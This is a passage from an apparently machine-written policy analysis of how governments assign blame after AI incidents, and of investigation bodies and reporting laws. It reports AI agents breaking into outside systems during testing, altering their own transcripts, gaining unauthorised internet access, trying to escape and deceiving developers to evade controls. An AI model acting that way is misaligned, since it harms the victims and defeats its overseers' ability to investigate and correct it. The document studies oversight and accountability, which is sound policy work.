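Public opinion also has limited influence on a particular leader. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did, so Trump had less to fear from his own party's voters. Across all adults, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But much of the opposition to data centres is about noise and pollution, so these votes were not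 always votes for AI safety. No poll can show how people would answer after a disaster with many deaths, especially if the president had just blamed China for it.

### The debate over warning shots

Writers on AI safety forums have long argued about whether a smaller AI disaster would make people careful enough to avoid a larger one. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in the LessWrong post *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people, such as researchers and officials, much more worried about existential risk from AI. A warning shot therefore changes minds by definition, but it is uncertain which real incidents would qualify and whether worried people would then choose restraint.

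Thalidomide is a good example for the optimists. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe, while an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market. When newspapers told her story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug regulation bill had been stuck in Congress. It became law that October and required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Kefauver had begun by investigating high drug prices, so he had a remedy ready when the disaster became news, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

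An Astral Codex Ten post predicts an even stronger reaction to an AI catastrophe. It argues that governments overreact after catastrophes, and that even a very small one, such as a faulty AI inserting malicious code and bringing down a few websites, could affect the AI industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. The post therefore recommends modest rules now, partly to prevent harsher ones later. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against the prediction about very small incidents, because it was arguably more serious than the website example and the US government responded with a voluntary accord.

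In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (2022) doubted that a serious AI incident would lead governments to restrain AI. He pointed out that COVID-19 had killed millions of people without leading governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people profit from this research, whereas the companies that profit from AI are among the richest in the world. Soares thought that if governments could not agree to stop the research after a pandemic, they were unlikely to do better with AI.

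Later events complicate his example. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and paused it in the United States until officials wrote new rules. His administration blamed the pandemic on a laboratory in Wuhan. Here, blaming an accident in a rival country led to restraint at home, probably because the blame also fell on a kind of research that Americans did and funded. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and that delay could be far too long for AI.

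Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, argued in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024) that even an AI company that caught its model trying to escape might keep using it. He expected some staff to say that the evidence was ambiguous or that the model was only imitating science fiction, and managers to worry about losing ground to competitors. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports his view, since the company kept testing after several internal warnings. But it did pause important work once the agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it, a stronger response than his argument might suggest.

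Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so believers in warning shots can reasonably say it was too small to test their view. Deaths would give Congress a stronger reason to act, but would also give everyone involved a stronger reason to blame somebody else. If the agent in the hospital shutdown ran on a Chinese open-weight model, officials who already wanted to race could cite the dead patients as Bessent cited the French refrigerators. If it ran on an American model whose developer had ignored its own tests, the same deaths would help Lieu pass his bill.

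## Investigations and reporting rules that settle the facts

Leaders can blame the wrong culprit for longer when no independent party has examined the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers could study only the period and questions that OpenAI had agreed to. In aviation, by contrast, a public body with no stake in the answer establishes the causes of an accident, and courts and regulators deal with fault separately.

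### Causes and fault in aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The sole stated purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Anyone who wants to apportion blame or liability must do so in separate proceedings, where the annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements. The rules are written this way because a mechanic who expects to lose his licence for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet, and other mechanics will then go on making the same mistake.

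The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within about 30 days and a final one within a year if they can.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because that department includes the FAA, whose decisions the board often has to examine. The board's five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its staff can enter an accident site, take wreckage for testing, inspect records and issue subpoenas. They invite the airline and the manufacturer to contribute engineers but exclude lawyers and insurers.

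The board can recommend changes but cannot fine anyone or write rules. The transportation secretary has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence. Under the board's regulations, this ban covers its conclusions about the cause but not its investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can therefore show a jury what the flight recorder measured, but needs another expert to explain why the plane crashed.

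The NTSB's independence has limits. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued to get his job back. Even so, the board has since blamed the federal government for the collision of an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The day after the crash, Trump suggested, without evidence, that diversity policies at the FAA had contributed. A year later the board concluded that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The FAA had also failed to act on recommendations to move the helicopters away.

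Promising not to assign fault did not make everyone willing to talk. The board could not punish FAA employees, but their employer still could. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that many of them "were afraid to talk to us" and did not want formal interviews, according to AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review* (2026).

### What an AI investigation would need

Airliners carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, but AI agents have nothing as dependable. Some of OpenAI's agents could alter their own transcripts, so investigators would need logs stored where the agents cannot edit them. They would also need a copy of the exact model version, with its instructions, tools and the environment it worked in, since a developer may update or withdraw a model within weeks.

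With such a copy, investigators could repeat the task and measure how often the agent misbehaves, but they would need many runs. If an agent attacks its surroundings in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing an attack at least once is about 63% in 100 runs and 95% in 300. A developer that repeats the task ten times and sees nothing unusual has only weak evidence that the agent doesn't misbehave.

The EU's AI Act includes a useful rule on preserving evidence. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The provider can still switch the system off at once, which may be necessary to prevent more harm.

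Investigators would also need the power to demand evidence from the deployer, the cloud companies whose machines the agent used, and every developer whose model might have been involved. If an outsider searched a developer's logs and found no match, that would be much stronger evidence than the developer's own denial.

Investigators would need to understand both AI training and computer intrusions. They would also need analysis software that doesn't come from the company under investigation, unlike METR, which had to rely heavily on OpenAI's model to read the transcripts. Some would need security clearances, because intelligence agencies may hold the only evidence of whether a foreign government was involved. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes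 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would face the same limits when investigating an incident.

Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and METR published its findings 36 days after the admission. A careful inquiry can't finish in two days, but it can publish in stages. Less than six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB issued a preliminary report and an urgent recommendation to close a helicopter route when planes were using certain runways. An AI board could begin with a short bulletin that lists the systems involved and the explanations the evidence has ruled out.

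### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. Laws in California and the EU already require AI companies to report some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its trained parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
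| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
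| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The two American laws apply only to developers of the largest models. The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will matter little until its main rules for those systems apply. A voluntary EU code of practice sets more precise deadlines for general-purpose models, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

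California's SB 53 has narrow reporting triggers. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the agent in the hospital shutdown had escaped its developer's control and killed three patients, the developer would have to report the incident, but it might not have to if a criminal had ordered the shutdown. The developer would therefore have to decide whether the cause was misuse or misalignment, one of the hardest questions in an investigation, before it knew whether it had to report the incident.

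It is also unclear whether SB 53 would require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, so only the trigger for deception could plausibly apply. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, the incident would be reportable only if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

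These laws also don't ensure that the victim finds out. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI gave notice only on 10 September, by writing to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). That was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI discovered the break-in, depending on the date in August.

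Several bills in Congress would cover more. The AI Incident Reporting Act, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. If the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI noticed on 26 May had counted as dangerous activity, the company would have had to report it by 2 June, more than five weeks before the break-in. But Commerce would choose which models the law covered, and it might not have included an unreleased prototype.

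U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, relies on voluntary reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so it would still miss the companies with the most to hide. Its broader definition covers any event that materially increases the risk to life, health, property or the environment, so a near miss would count. The bill would also link separate reports of one incident under a single identifier. This could have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence and put it together almost by accident.

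### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had a body for investigating major hacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members came from government and private companies, served part-time, and could not issue subpoenas.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen digital key to forge login credentials and read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud service in 2023. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also exposed a misleading explanation from Microsoft, which had announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a file created after a software crash, although it had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft publicly corrected this only in March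 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

The report shows that an inquiry with no power to punish can still criticise a powerful company. Microsoft later tied part of its executives' pay to security. But the board depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and a company less concerned about its government contracts might have refused.

The board also depended on the department that housed it. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

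### Two bills for an investigation board

Two bills introduced in the autumn of 2026 would create a new board. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act copies several features of the NTSB. According to Johnson, the board would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal fault. It would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight, which none of the official inquiries into OpenAI was set up to do. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would accept anonymous reports of near misses.

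The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, followed on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would create a review board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would have no enforcement powers, would not assign civil or criminal liability, and could open an investigation only by majority vote. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

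Markey's design is better suited to settling a dispute over blame. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the ROOT CAUSE board might have to judge its own department's failures, and the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows how vulnerable a board in that position can be. The Republican bill's advantage is that it has sponsors from both parties. Both boards would mainly study cyber incidents, so neither is an obvious choice for investigating an AI system that gave fatal medical advice or helped someone make a biological weapon.

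Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to run their own investigations of AI companies. Markey appears to want both kinds of inquiry. Lau and colleagues report that when someone suggested televised trials of technology executives on election night, he replied that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Witnesses who expect televised hearings may be less open with a board that promises not to blame them.

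### An independent body for attribution

A national board cannot compel evidence abroad, and other countries may not trust its conclusions. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), John Davis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members would be technical experts from companies and universities, along with specialists in law and policy. Governments could not join, because other countries would suspect them of political motives. The consortium would work with the victims, then publish its evidence, methods and degree of confidence so that others could check them, but it would not punish anyone.

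Nobody has set up this consortium. It might have given other governments an independent check on France's accusation against Iran over the hacked refrigerators. But leaving governments out would not remove every conflict of interest, because security companies have customers and home governments. Microsoft, which is often a target and a supplier of evidence, paid for the study. The consortium would also have no legal power to demand developers' logs, so after an escaped test, the company responsible could refuse to share them.

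Annex 13 suggests a different arrangement, though applying it to AI is an inference. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the investigation when an American company's agents broke into the Australian portal, because the harm occurred there. The United States, as the country that "designed" the model, would have had a right to take part and a duty to supply relevant information. This would require a treaty, and each country would have to accept that it might lead the next investigation or have to supply information to it.

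### The US–China incident channel

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the closest thing to an international arrangement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally viewed any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Interest revived in the spring of 2026 because Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed both governments.

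The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Each promised "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but there was no starting date, no definition of a qualifying incident and no list of what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither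 government had announced using the channel, though a confidential alert might never become public.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what the channel might cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notice. He also said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so the US government might learn of an escaped agent from the Chinese government.

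Claims made through the channel would also be hard to verify. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. The other side would have little reason to believe such a claim without seeing logs, which might reveal how the model works or how to repeat the attack. The channel could still gain time, and a warning that names the affected systems before the victim has noticed anything is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attack.

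### Impunity, secrecy and rejected findings

A no-fault inquiry can shield a company if it is the only inquiry. Companies might also hand incriminating documents to a board in the hope of keeping them out of court. Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting what witnesses tell the board but not records that existed before the inquiry. Logs and internal warnings would remain available to regulators and victims. But some employees would still be afraid, because their own messages could be used against them outside the inquiry.

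Publishing a full account of an AI attack could also teach people how to repeat it. In aviation, the NTSB handles a milder version of this conflict by publishing transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio. An AI board could publish its conclusions and keep working attack code in a classified annex. California's SB 53 goes further by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, although the state must publish anonymised annual summaries. The exemption protects secrets, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a company told the state the truth.

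Governments sometimes reject findings they dislike. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed off the American coast in 1999, killing 217 people, Egypt asked the NTSB to investigate. The board concluded that the co-pilot's actions had put the plane into its dive. Egypt rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the international chemical weapons watchdog found Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The next year, the watchdog's members voted to let it name culprits itself, which allowed this kind of inquiry to resume.

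A rival country can also withhold what it knows. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner crashed in southern China with 132 people on board. American investigators took part because Boeing had built the plane, but by the third anniversary China had still not published a final report. If a country can withhold a report under an aviation treaty that almost every government has joined, it could more easily refuse to let investigators into an AI laboratory whose models it considers a military advantage.

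### Evidence that inquiries help

The evidence that such bodies improve learning is good but mostly indirect. Flying has become far safer since countries adopted Annex 13, but better engines, radar and training also contributed. By its own count, the NTSB has long had about four-fifths of its recommendations adopted, but some of those changes would have happened anyway.

A 1974 plane crash shows more clearly how reporting can prevent harm. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, because pilots did not trust the FAA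 with reports of their own mistakes. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Markey's anonymous reports of near misses would serve the same purpose for AI.

There is less evidence that inquiries reduce fights over blame. No study has compared similar disasters with and without an inquiry, and governments may be more willing to allow an independent one when they have little to fear from it. The Washington collision suggests that an inquiry can shift the argument from the cause to the remedy. Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House transportation committee, waited for the board's report before deciding how to legislate, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). Both chambers then presented their bills as carrying out the board's recommendations.

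They then spent most of 2026 arguing about which bill did so. The main dispute was over equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, which the board had recommended since 2008. A Senate bill requiring it fell one vote short in the House in February. Homendy called the House's own bill "watered-down" and objected that its sponsors were wrongly presenting it as the board's recommendations, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). Negotiators agreed on 17 November to require the equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft, according to Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). They had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, almost 22 months after an army helicopter flew into the jet's path.
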